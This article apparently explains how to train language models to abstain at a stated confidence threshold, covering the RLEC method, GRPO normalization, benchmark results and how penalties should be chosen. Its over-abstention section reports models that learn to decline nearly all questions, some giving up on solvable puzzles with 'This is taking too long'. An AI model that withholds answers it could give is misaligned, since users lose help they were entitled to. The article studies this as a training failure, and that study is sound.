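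Suppose half of the responses in a group are wrong and the other half abstain. At t = 0.5, wrong answers score −1 and abstentions 0, so the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives wrong answers an advantage of −1 and abstentions +1. At t = 0.9, wrong answers score −9, so the mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The advantages are still −1 and +1, even though the penalty is nine times as large. Without the division, they would be ±0.5 at t = 0.5 and ±4.5 at t = 0.9.

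The same thing happens in any group with exactly two different rewards. If a share s of the responses earns the higher reward, the advantages are √((1 − s)/s) for those responses and −√(s/(1 − s)) for the rest. Neither formula contains t. A group in which every response earns the same reward still provides no training signal.

The size of the penalty still matters in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group of eight with one right answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions, the abstentions have an advantage of 0 at t = 0.5, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. At t = 0.9, their advantage is +0.33, and the advantage of the right answer falls from 2 to 0.66. But when the ByteDance team counted the groups during training, those with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer. Groups in which every response got the same reward eventually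 dominated, and most of the others had only two different rewards.

To see what the model learns from two-reward groups, suppose it is equally confident on 100 questions and its answer is right on 70 of them. On each question, half of its responses give that answer and half abstain. At 70% accuracy, it should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. Training on the 70 questions where its answer is right pushes it toward answering, and training on the other 30 pushes it toward abstaining.

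With the division, every push has a size of 1, so the pushes toward answering outweigh those toward abstaining by 70 to 30 at both thresholds. Without it, each push toward answering has a size of 0.5, while each push toward abstaining has a size of 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 4.5 at t = 0.9. The totals then favor answering by 35 to 15 at t = 0.5 and abstaining by 135 to 35 at t = 0.9, as the rule requires.

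In this example, a model trained with the division would learn to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. Two months before the ByteDance paper, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They considered a model that answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer. In a group of eight, the lone answer has an advantage of about +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, regardless of the penalty. With a penalty of 4.5 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but training pushes it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

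Che and colleagues also found that the division doesn't always move the threshold. In their analysis, the threshold stays at the value the penalty implies when a large group contains many answers as well as abstentions. This fits the ByteDance team's finding that groups with all three outcomes keep some information about t. Bottman and Oblomkov, who studied fixed rewards for abstaining, left the division out of their training because it shifts the point at which a model learns to answer.

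### What RLEC changes

The ByteDance team calls its method RLEC, short for Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets. RLEC still subtracts the group average from each reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation.

Dropping the division lets the penalty affect training, but the penalties at high thresholds are very large. The model uses the same weights at every threshold, so a few groups with high thresholds can outweigh all the others in an update. The number of such groups varies from batch to batch, which can make training unstable.

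RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards at a given threshold by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number between 0 and 1. A right answer earns (1 − t)^b, a wrong one loses t(1 − t)^(b − 1), and an abstention still earns 0. The table shows the rewards at t = 0.9.

| b | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | −2.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |

In every row, a wrong answer costs nine times what a right one earns, so the best decision doesn't change. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

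q(1 − t)^b − (1 − q) × t(1 − t)^(b − 1) = (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t).

The first factor on the right is positive for every t below 1, so answering beats abstaining exactly when q is above t, whatever the value of b. This scaling would have no effect in standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that all the rewards share.

The choice of b does change how strongly training pushes the model. In the example with 70 right answers, abstaining wins 135 to 35 at t = 0.9 when b is 0, but only 13.5 to 3.5 when b is 1. A lower b makes the training signal stronger but less stable. RLEC starts with b at 0 and raises it steadily to 1 during training.

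The team trained two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with groups of eight responses. Half of the 30,000 training questions were math problems, and the rest came from HotpotQA, with some of the relevant passages removed. The threshold was 0 in a tenth of the cases and otherwise a random value up to 0.9, so the unscaled penalty never exceeded 9 points.

The prompt told the model to give a final answer only if it was at least that confident, and otherwise to write "I am not sure." It didn't mention points or penalties.

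### Results on eight benchmarks

The team first repeated Wu and colleagues' method with this new prompt. On both math and HotpotQA questions, the model again declined to answer about equally often at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. So the prompt's wording can't explain why RLEC succeeded where the earlier method failed.

The 4-billion-parameter model trained with RLEC declined about 19% of the questions at a threshold of 0.1 and about 49% at 0.9, averaged over eight benchmarks in math, science and factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold had little effect on three other models, one trained with right-or-wrong rewards, one with Wu and colleagues' method, and one with a fixed penalty of 1 point.

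The small model still fell short at the top of the range, reaching 81% when the prompt asked for 90%. At the bottom, it seems to have declined about as often as it should have. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right. Combined with the rounded figures above, this implies that it would have correctly answered roughly one in eight of the questions it declined at a threshold of 0.1.

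The next table compares RLEC with right-or-wrong rewards and with RLCR, which trains a model to report its confidence and leaves an outside program to apply the threshold. Average overconfidence is the average shortfall below the threshold, and Score is the average points per question with b = 1. The figures pool all questions from the eight benchmarks.

| Model and training | Accuracy when answering everything | Average overconfidence | Score |
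| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, right-or-wrong | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B, right-or-wrong | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

RLEC reduced the models' accuracy only slightly or not at all, whereas lost accuracy had been one of the problems with the first attempt. The larger model did better with RLEC than with RLCR on both other measures.

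The two small models are closer than the overconfidence column suggests. The small RLCR model's 0.090 probably comes from answering no questions at a threshold of 0.9, which this measure counts as overconfidence. At that threshold, the small RLEC model answered about half the questions and got too many wrong. RLCR's higher Score suggests it made better use of the same ability overall.

Pooling the questions also makes the larger RLEC model look better. Its average overconfidence rises from 0.001 to 0.083 if each benchmark counts equally, because good results on some benchmarks had offset large failures on others in the pooled average. That is still lower than RLCR's 0.092 and the 0.130 for right-or-wrong rewards.

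### Obscure facts remain a weak spot

The worst failure was on SimpleQA Verified, the test of short factual questions. The larger model's average overconfidence there was 0.368 with RLEC and 0.372 with right-or-wrong rewards, so it missed its thresholds about as badly as a model that had never trained on them. With RLCR, the figure was 0.367.

The RLEC model did decline many more of these questions. Its Score was −0.132, compared with −0.309 for the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. But it seems to have chosen which questions to decline almost at random. Its average shortfall of 0.368 implies that about 9% of the answers it gave at thresholds above 0 were right, close to the 8.3% it got right when it had to answer every question. It lost fewer points because it gave fewer answers, and it would have lost none if it had declined every question.

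The larger model was more selective on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. Its average overconfidence fell from 0.265 to 0.209, and its Score rose from −0.198 to −0.015. An overconfidence of 0.209 is about what a model would get if 30% of its answers were right at every threshold. That is better than the 20% this model got right when it answered every question, but far below the 80% or 90% a user might ask for.

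*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* suggests that errors on such tests more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves less room to separate questions the model can solve from those it can't. That doesn't fully explain the result, because a model that could tell it lacked a fact would decline to answer and easily meet a high threshold. The failure suggests that these models often can't tell when they lack a fact.

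The training questions may also have contributed. Solving a math problem gives the model steps to check, and in HotpotQA it can check whether the prompt contains the passage it needs. Neither task required the model to judge whether it remembered an obscure fact. Training on questions that require this might help, but the experiments didn't include any.

This limits how much RLEC can reduce hallucination. The method has its weakest results on errors such as wrong names and dates, which were the standard examples in the 2025 proposal.

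### Which changes made the difference?

When the team restored the division and left the rest of RLEC in place, the abstention rates at different thresholds were again nearly the same. This is the clearest evidence for their diagnosis. Removing the division had little effect on ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards, where the small model got 58.5% of the questions right with the division and 58.2% without it.

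Doubling the group size to 16 while keeping the division didn't help, and it roughly doubled the compute needed to generate responses. On HotpotQA, groups with all three outcomes still soon disappeared. More of them remained on the math problems, but the model still responded very little to the threshold. So it isn't enough for some groups to preserve the size of the penalty if most don't.

The evidence for raising b during training is weaker. The team also trained the small model with b fixed at three values, and the table compares the results.

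| Training | When thresholds began to matter | Accuracy when answering everything | Average overconfidence | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b rises from 0 to 1 | about halfway | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| b = 0 | early, with sharp swings | 57.0% | 0.010 | 0.222 |
| b = 0.5 | after about 400 steps | 57.2% | 0.008 | 0.222 |
| b = 1 | never | 58.3% | 0.029 | 0.198 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | never | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |

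Both b = 0 and b = 0.5 gave slightly less overconfidence and a slightly better Score than the rising schedule. The researchers preferred the schedule because it preserved the most accuracy among the versions that responded to thresholds, but its lead was less than half a percentage point, though it was more than three points on the AIME problems. They trained each version only once, so they can't say how much of these differences is due to chance.

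The model with b = 1 didn't learn to distinguish thresholds, yet its Score rose from 0.167 to 0.198, about two-thirds of the gain from the full method. Most of the improvement in Score can therefore come from a general increase in caution. The change in abstention from one threshold to another is better evidence that a model is following the number in its prompt.

Terven and colleagues give a reason why rewards with b = 1 are hard to learn from. With these rewards, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong answer earns −t. If every response in a group is an answer, raising the threshold t lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the change. So even without the division, the threshold directly affects a model trained with these rewards only through groups that contain at least one abstention.

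### Steps of one percentage point

The team tested finer control on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, raising the threshold in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95 and sampling 1,024 responses per problem at each step. The model declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, apart from small fluctuations, and its selective accuracy generally met or exceeded the threshold. The pattern continued between 0.90 and 0.95, outside the range used in training.

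Wrong answers also fell much faster than correct ones. At the lower thresholds, the share of correct responses hardly changed, while many wrong ones disappeared. A model that had only become more reluctant to answer would have lost both at a similar rate.

The researchers chose AIME for this test because the model often fails its problems but can still solve a meaningful share of them. They expected less from factual questions. The smooth curves also depend on averaging a very large number of responses, so someone who asks one question at a threshold of 0.71 and again at 0.72 is unlikely to notice a difference.

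Another experiment suggests that how often a model declines depends on its ability as well as on the threshold. When the team raised the larger model's limit from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to 16,000 in both training and testing, its accuracy on AIME rose from 27% to 39%. On other math problems, it declined less often at high thresholds than the version with the lower limit. This is expected, because a model that can solve more problems has more answers that meet a given threshold.

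### Better control, but not better self-knowledge

When the larger model answered the same share of questions after training with RLEC or RLCR, its error rate on the questions it answered was similar. RLEC was slightly better when all questions counted equally, and RLCR was slightly better when all benchmarks did. RLEC therefore doesn't seem to make a model much better than RLCR does at recognizing which of its answers are wrong.

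Users can make the RLEC model more cautious than the RLCR model. The RLEC model could reach lower coverage, because the RLCR model reported high confidence so often that the outside program could not filter out more answers. The RLEC model also responds to thresholds between the 0.1 steps in which the RLCR model reported its confidence.

However, RLEC has to generate a new response for each threshold, whereas RLCR needs only one response for all thresholds. RLEC suits a system in which someone sets the threshold in advance and wants a direct answer or an abstention.

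### Have other groups obtained the same result?

No other group appears to have replicated RLEC yet. Two groups outside ByteDance have trained single models on several stated penalties or thresholds without dividing by the standard deviation, and both got a much weaker response.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They drew the penalty for a wrong answer at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 points, which correspond to thresholds from 0 to 91%, and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, the abstention rate varied by 34 percentage points across the models.

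The combined model behaved much like one trained on the average penalty of 3.6 points but scored slightly worse. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, this can happen because a model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same expected reward as it would if the penalty were always 3.6. It can therefore improve for a long time by learning a single good level of caution. Using the stated penalty increases its reward only once it has learned to behave differently at different penalties.

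They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that leaves out the division the ByteDance team blames. Removing that step may be necessary, but it wasn't enough in this experiment. The prompt may have made the task harder, because it stated the penalty and the model had to work out the threshold.

Terven and colleagues stated the threshold itself when they trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, using thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and rewards equivalent to b = 1. As a control, they trained the same model on the same prompts but always calculated the reward as if the threshold were 0.75. They trained each version with three random seeds. The table shows average coverage on 200 TriviaQA questions. For the last row, they instead trained a separate component to estimate whether an answer was right, then applied the threshold outside the model.

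| Version | t = 0.60 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.90 | t = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 78.0% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Reward follows the stated threshold | 29.8% | 30.3% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Reward always uses 0.75 | 46.3% | 47.5% | 43.7% | 43.0% |
| Separate component, outside rule | 45.7% | 33.5% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

Training made the model far more cautious, but the threshold still had little effect. On the full test of 2,000 questions, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points in the model whose reward followed the threshold and by 2.2 points in the control. This small response therefore can't have come from matching the reward to the threshold.

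These results agree with the ByteDance team's finding that b = 1 doesn't teach a model to distinguish thresholds. They don't test the full RLEC method, which starts with much stronger penalties.

The amount of training also differed by a factor of about 100. Each of Terven and colleagues' models learned from about 12,000 responses, and Mohamadi and colleagues' combined model learned from about 300,000. RLEC used 1.2 million responses, from five passes through 30,000 questions with eight responses per question each time. In the RLEC runs, results at the highest threshold separated from those at the others only about halfway through training, so the other two groups may have stopped too early to see a similar change.

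## When do penalties make a model decline too much?

Over-abstention means declining questions that a model would have answered correctly often enough to meet the threshold. In published experiments, models decline heavily mostly when the threshold is near or above their average accuracy. Some of this declining is correct. With a 90% threshold, for example, a model that is usually unsure may have few answers that deserve enough confidence. The rest is a training failure in which the model learns that "I don't know" is safe before it learns which questions it can answer.

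### How a model learns to decline everything

If a model can't yet tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the share that are right is below the threshold, answering everything loses points on average, while declining everything scores 0. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model could score above 0 at a threshold of 0.75 by answering only the 40 safest, but it first has to learn which 40 those are.

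A model that declines nearly everything gets little chance to learn to answer more often. If only 1% of its responses are answers, about 8% of the groups of eight in GRPO training contain any answer. In the other groups every response scores 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Wrong answers can also affect training more than right ones. With a 10-point penalty and no division by the standard deviation, a lone wrong answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of −8.75, while a lone right one has an advantage of only +0.875.

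Mohamadi and colleagues saw penalties make models decline too often on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty. About 80 steps into training, the copy with a 10-point penalty was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it declined only about 10% of them, though still more than 95% of the hard ones. The copy with a 20-point penalty ended up declining everything.

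Under a 20-point penalty, the copy trained with a 10-point penalty would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for declining everything. The limit on response length probably contributed to the collapse. At the start of training, about 90% of responses to hard puzzles ran past the limit, and each of those lost 30 points, one and a half times the penalty.

The same model also declined 99.6% of medical exam questions when it was trained on them with a 10-point penalty, but here that may have been right. Of the copies that still answered, the most accurate was trained with a 5-point penalty and got 87% of its answers right. Under a 10-point penalty, answering gains points on average only if more than 91% of answers are right, so that copy would have lost about 3 points per hundred questions.

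A model's earlier training can matter as much as the penalty. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on competition math. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention lost 0.25, which implies a confidence threshold of 37.5%. A copy trained only this way never declined and got 66% of the problems right. They first taught another copy to say "I don't know" to problems it had got wrong. After the same training, that copy declined 81% of the problems and got 9% right. Per hundred problems, the first copy gained a net 32 points and the second lost a net 22.

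Jha and colleagues report that about 60% of responses were "I don't know" after the preparation, and they believe reinforcement learning could not correct this. A copy that went through the preparation on medical questions declined only 8% of them, so the preparation isn't always harmful. The model that skipped it had declined only 0.03% of the math problems before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce.

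### What a fixed penalty does to coverage

The table shows results for the MATH models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained for each penalty, next to results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. Each row covers a separate pair of models, and all figures are percentages of all questions.

| Penalty | Threshold | Math: right | Math: wrong | Math: declined | Medical: right | Medical: wrong | Medical: declined |
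| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 78.9 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | under 0.4 | under 0.4 | 99.6 |

On math, a 1-point penalty nearly halved the errors compared with no penalty, while reducing right answers by less than one per hundred problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 led to 19 fewer right answers and only 2.5 fewer wrong ones. The model gave up 7.6 right answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile when an error loses 10 points but not when it loses 5.

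By the same reasoning, the math model with a 2-point penalty was slightly too cautious. Compared with the 1-point model, it gave up about nine right answers for each error it avoided. Under the 2-point penalty, it would have scored 1.4 points more per hundred problems by behaving like the 1-point model, but this small gap could be due to chance.

With a 5-point penalty, the medical model gave wrong answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, but it answered only about one question in fourteen.

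Jha and colleagues found a sharper drop on MedMCQA. They kept the penalty at 1 point and varied r, the points for abstaining, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2.

| Points for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
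| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The paper concludes that larger models cope better with rewards for abstaining, but average accuracy alone could explain much of the contrast between Granite and Qwen. Before training, with no option to decline, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, which lies between the thresholds where its coverage collapsed. Qwen got 67.5% right, which is above every threshold in the table. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but a jump from 7% to 78% declined is too large to be chance.

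The pattern also holds for a 1-point penalty on factual questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with this penalty and no points for abstaining. They used standard GRPO, including the division that hides the size of the penalty. The division does little harm here because it pushes a model toward a threshold of 50%, which is the threshold a 1-point penalty implies.

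The untrained Llama-3.1-8B already got 83% of grade-school math problems right, and the trained version declined 2.7% of them. Without documents to consult, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B got only 8% right on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and the trained version declined 91%. Even after declining so many, the trained version got just 40% of its remaining answers right, which is below the 50% threshold. Its main fault there was therefore choosing the wrong questions to answer.

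In training, Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried awarding or deducting half a point for abstaining. On the test set from the same source as the training questions, with documents supplied, the Llama model declined 15% of questions after training with the deduction, 24% when abstentions scored 0 and 34% with the award. They recommend scoring abstentions as 0 because this gave the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones. But that measure also scores an abstention as 0. If the test awards half a point for abstaining, the model trained with that award scores 51.6 points per hundred questions, against 49.2 for the model trained with abstentions scored as 0.

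### Silence can produce a low error rate

A model can cut its error rate by declining questions at random, even if it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In the example of 100 questions, a model that answers everything gets 38 wrong. If it declined half the questions at random, it would average 19 wrong, but it would also lose half of its right answers on average, and its selective accuracy would stay at 62%.

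Something close to this happened in the *TruthRL* experiments, which included R-Tuning for comparison. This older method fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer in many attempts. On grade-school math, the R-Tuning model had the lowest error rate of the five versions compared, at 6.4%, but it declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. Without this fine-tuning, the model solved 83%.

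The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average results on four sets of factual questions, which it was given without documents. The share of questions it declined and its selective accuracy are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
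| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| TruthRL, 1-point penalty | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning lowered the error rate by 20 points, but the answers it gave were no more reliable than before. The model trained with the 1-point penalty declined about as often but kept nearly all of its right answers.

Coverage and selective accuracy together show when a model declines too much, and a risk–coverage curve makes the comparison easier. It plots the share of answers that are wrong against the share of questions answered, at several levels of caution. Declining more questions lowers coverage, but it lowers risk only if the model declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong, rather than declining at random.

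On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues' model with a 10-point penalty answered 66% of the problems, and 4.2% of its answers were wrong. They also used RLCR to train a model to report its confidence, and had an outside program apply the matching 91% threshold. That combination answered only 45% of the problems, and 5.7% of its answers were wrong. Over-abstention at high thresholds can therefore also occur when an outside program, rather than the model, decides whether to answer.

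Some measures of abstention reward models for declining to answer. Jha and colleagues report "abstention recall", the number of abstentions divided by the total of abstentions and wrong answers. The Granite model that declined every question scores 100%.

A more direct check is to count the declined questions that a model could have answered. Mohamadi and colleagues looked up how the model with no penalty had done on the problems that each MATH model usually declined.

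| Penalty | Problems usually declined, of 2,538 | Right without a penalty | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 154 | 34% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 41% | 67% |
| 5 | 321 | 55% | 83% |
| 10 | 878 | 75% | 91% |

Each figure in the third column is below the threshold, so declining the whole batch was better than answering all of it. But a batch with an average of 75% can contain many problems that the model would nearly always solve. For example, the model with no penalty solved one logic puzzle on every attempt, while the model with a 10-point penalty declined it 72% of the time. In that case, the response followed the same reasoning as a correct solution but gave up just before the end. Of 44 sampled abstentions on the puzzles, 59% mentioned time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long".

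In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such mistakes during training. They start from the 1-point penalty and then add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers in its group that are right. The advantage falls by 0.67 when five of six attempts are right and rises by 0.67 when five of six are wrong. A group without attempts gets no adjustment, so the method can't help a model that already declines everything.

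The effect was small. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B did better than the same model without the adjustment on 17 of 31 question sets, and its accuracy was 72.6% compared with 72.7%. They ran each training only once, so that result could easily be luck. They don't report coverage. Their main measure, abstention F1, combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined.

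These measures are easy to misread. Gemini 3 had a perfect F1 on controversial questions but an accuracy of 50%. Pan and colleagues attribute this to severe over-abstention, but a perfect F1 means that every abstention was warranted, so by their own measure the low accuracy must have another cause.

### Passing declined questions to a bolder model

A developer can recover some of the lost coverage by passing each declined question to a less cautious model. Mohamadi and colleagues ordered their MATH models from most to least cautious. The model with the 10-point penalty gets each problem first. If it declines, the problem goes to the 5-point model, and so on until one answers.

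| Penalties of the models, in order | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average number of queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.00 |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |

The last model in the chain adds 1.4 right answers and 3.1 wrong ones per hundred problems, so including it makes sense only if errors do little harm. The model with no penalty reaches 91.1% by a majority vote over 16 attempts, and the full chain comes close to that with about a tenth of the queries.

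Still, the chain of four gains very little over the 1-point model on its own, which got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong with a single query. The chain does add information about how reliable an answer is, because a user could be told which model answered, and an answer from the first model is right about 96% of the time.

Asking the same model again also works, and the results show that it declined somewhat too often at first. On the logic puzzles, the 1-point model got 77.5% right and declined 19.5% on the first try. With up to 64 tries per puzzle, it got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%. About four in five of the answers gained by retrying were therefore right, while only one in two needs to be right to break even under a 1-point penalty.

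### Would people keep using a model that says "I don't know"?

The practical objection to penalties is that people might abandon an assistant that often declines to answer. The little evidence available shows that users react differently. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes how people responded to AVA, an AI tool for policy and development research that says "I don't know" when it lacks evidence. One participant found this very useful and called it "half of the answer". Another said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google." A third wanted the tool to suggest where else to look, as a helpful colleague would.

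These remarks suggest that how an assistant words an abstention matters, and that a bare refusal is the least useful way to abstain. But they come from individual users of a specialist tool, and they don't show how many people would stop using it, or how often an assistant can decline before they do.

How often a model declines depends heavily on what people ask. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the *TruthRL* version of Llama declined fewer than 3% of grade-school math problems but nearly half of the factual questions it had to answer from memory. An assistant could use a low confidence threshold for casual questions and a high one where errors would do more harm.

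User satisfaction also doesn't measure how confident errors affect people. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave participants questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Compared with people who had no AI advice, participants who had it almost stopped admitting that they didn't know, were right about a third as often, and were nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy and penalizing errors helped, but participants with AI advice still suspended judgment far less than those without it. The experiment exaggerates the everyday harm, since real assistants are often right, and it doesn't test whether an assistant that abstains would make people more careful.

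One way to estimate confidence is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. Another objection to this method is that it multiplies the computing needed for each reply. A model trained with penalties avoids this because it generates a single response, either an answer or "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues argue that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. Their example is a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. The example supports their claim that small models can recognize their limits, but most questions people ask an assistant are on subjects it has learned something about, so the difficulty of making that estimate remains.

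## How large should the penalty be, and who should set it?

The right penalty depends on what happens after the model replies. Suppose a right answer is worth B to the person asking, a wrong one costs H, and an abstention is worth A, all in the same unit. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, answering is worth qB − (1 − q)H on average. That is more than A exactly when

q > (A + H)/(B + H).

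The right-hand side is the threshold t. The matching penalty, t/(1 − t), is (A + H)/(B − A), which is how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, divided by how much better a right answer is than no answer. With B = 1 and A = 0, the penalty is H, as in the 2025 proposal. The unit doesn't matter, because doubling all three values leaves the threshold unchanged.

### Three cases with assumed values

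Someone wants to settle a friendly argument about who directed a film. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.25 because it would be mildly embarrassing, and abstaining scores 0. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

The benefit and penalty for a legal citation can be measured in minutes. A lawyer would need 30 minutes to find a court case that supports a point, but only 5 to check one that the model suggests. A right suggestion therefore saves 25 minutes and a wrong one wastes 5. The threshold is 5/30, or about 17%, which is lower than for the film question. If checking took 15 minutes, the threshold would be 50%.

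If the lawyer files the citation without checking it, a correct one saves the full 30 minutes, but an invented case might take 50 hours (3,000 minutes) of extra work and apologies, so the threshold is 99%. Careless checking also raises the threshold. If the lawyer misses one bad citation in 50, a wrong suggestion loses 5 minutes plus a fiftieth of 3,000 minutes, or 65 minutes on average, and the threshold is 72%.

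The third case is a drug dose that nobody will check. Suppose a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good. If the treatment can wait, abstaining is worth 0 and the threshold is 99%. If the patient urgently needs the drug and there is nobody else to ask, abstaining does harm too, and valuing it at −60 lowers the threshold to 39%.

| Case | Right | No answer | Wrong | Threshold | Penalty |
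| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film question | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 20% | 0.25 |
| Citation, checked | 25 | 0 | −5 | 17% | 0.2 |
| Citation, check misses 1 in 50 | 25 | 0 | −65 | 72% | 2.6 |
| Citation, unchecked | 30 | 0 | −3,000 | 99% | 100 |
| Dose, can wait | 1 | 0 | −99 | 99% | 99 |
| Dose, urgent | 1 | −60 | −99 | 39% | 0.64 |

The threshold in the last row depends heavily on the assumed harm of going untreated. If that harm were valued at −20 instead of −60, the threshold would be 79%. But if a pharmacist can supply the right dose within minutes, an abstention is worth almost as much as a right answer. Valuing it at 0.9 raises the threshold to 99.9%.

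### Medicine uses the same odds

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a test gives a patient's probability of having a disease and a doctor has to decide whether to act on it. One of their tools is decision curve analysis, which dates from 2006. It scores a test by its net benefit:

true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients and t is the probability above which the doctor acts. If right answers replace true positives and wrong answers replace false positives, this is the average score per question under the 2025 proposal.

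The method avoids having to put a value on each outcome. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, notes that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But patients may be able to say at what level of risk they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 80/20 = 4.

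For a language model, the equivalent is to ask users how sure the model would have to be before they preferred its answer to no answer. Their replies would be rough, because in the exam experiments described earlier, the certainty people required changed with how the scoring rule was framed.

The threshold is a matter of preference, so researchers calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labeling the threshold axis "preference". *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* focuses on thresholds from 5% to 30% for referring a breast cell sample for expert review or further tissue tests. At 5%, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% about 2.3 times as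 much. According to the study, a single threshold would represent only one such preference.

Researchers also compare each test with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. For a language model, these correspond to answering every question and declining every question. In the earlier example of 100 questions, answering everything is better up to a threshold of 62%, and declining everything is better above that. A model that doesn't beat both policies at a user's threshold doesn't help that user decide which answers to trust.

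### Is 1 right for homework and 100 for diagnosis?

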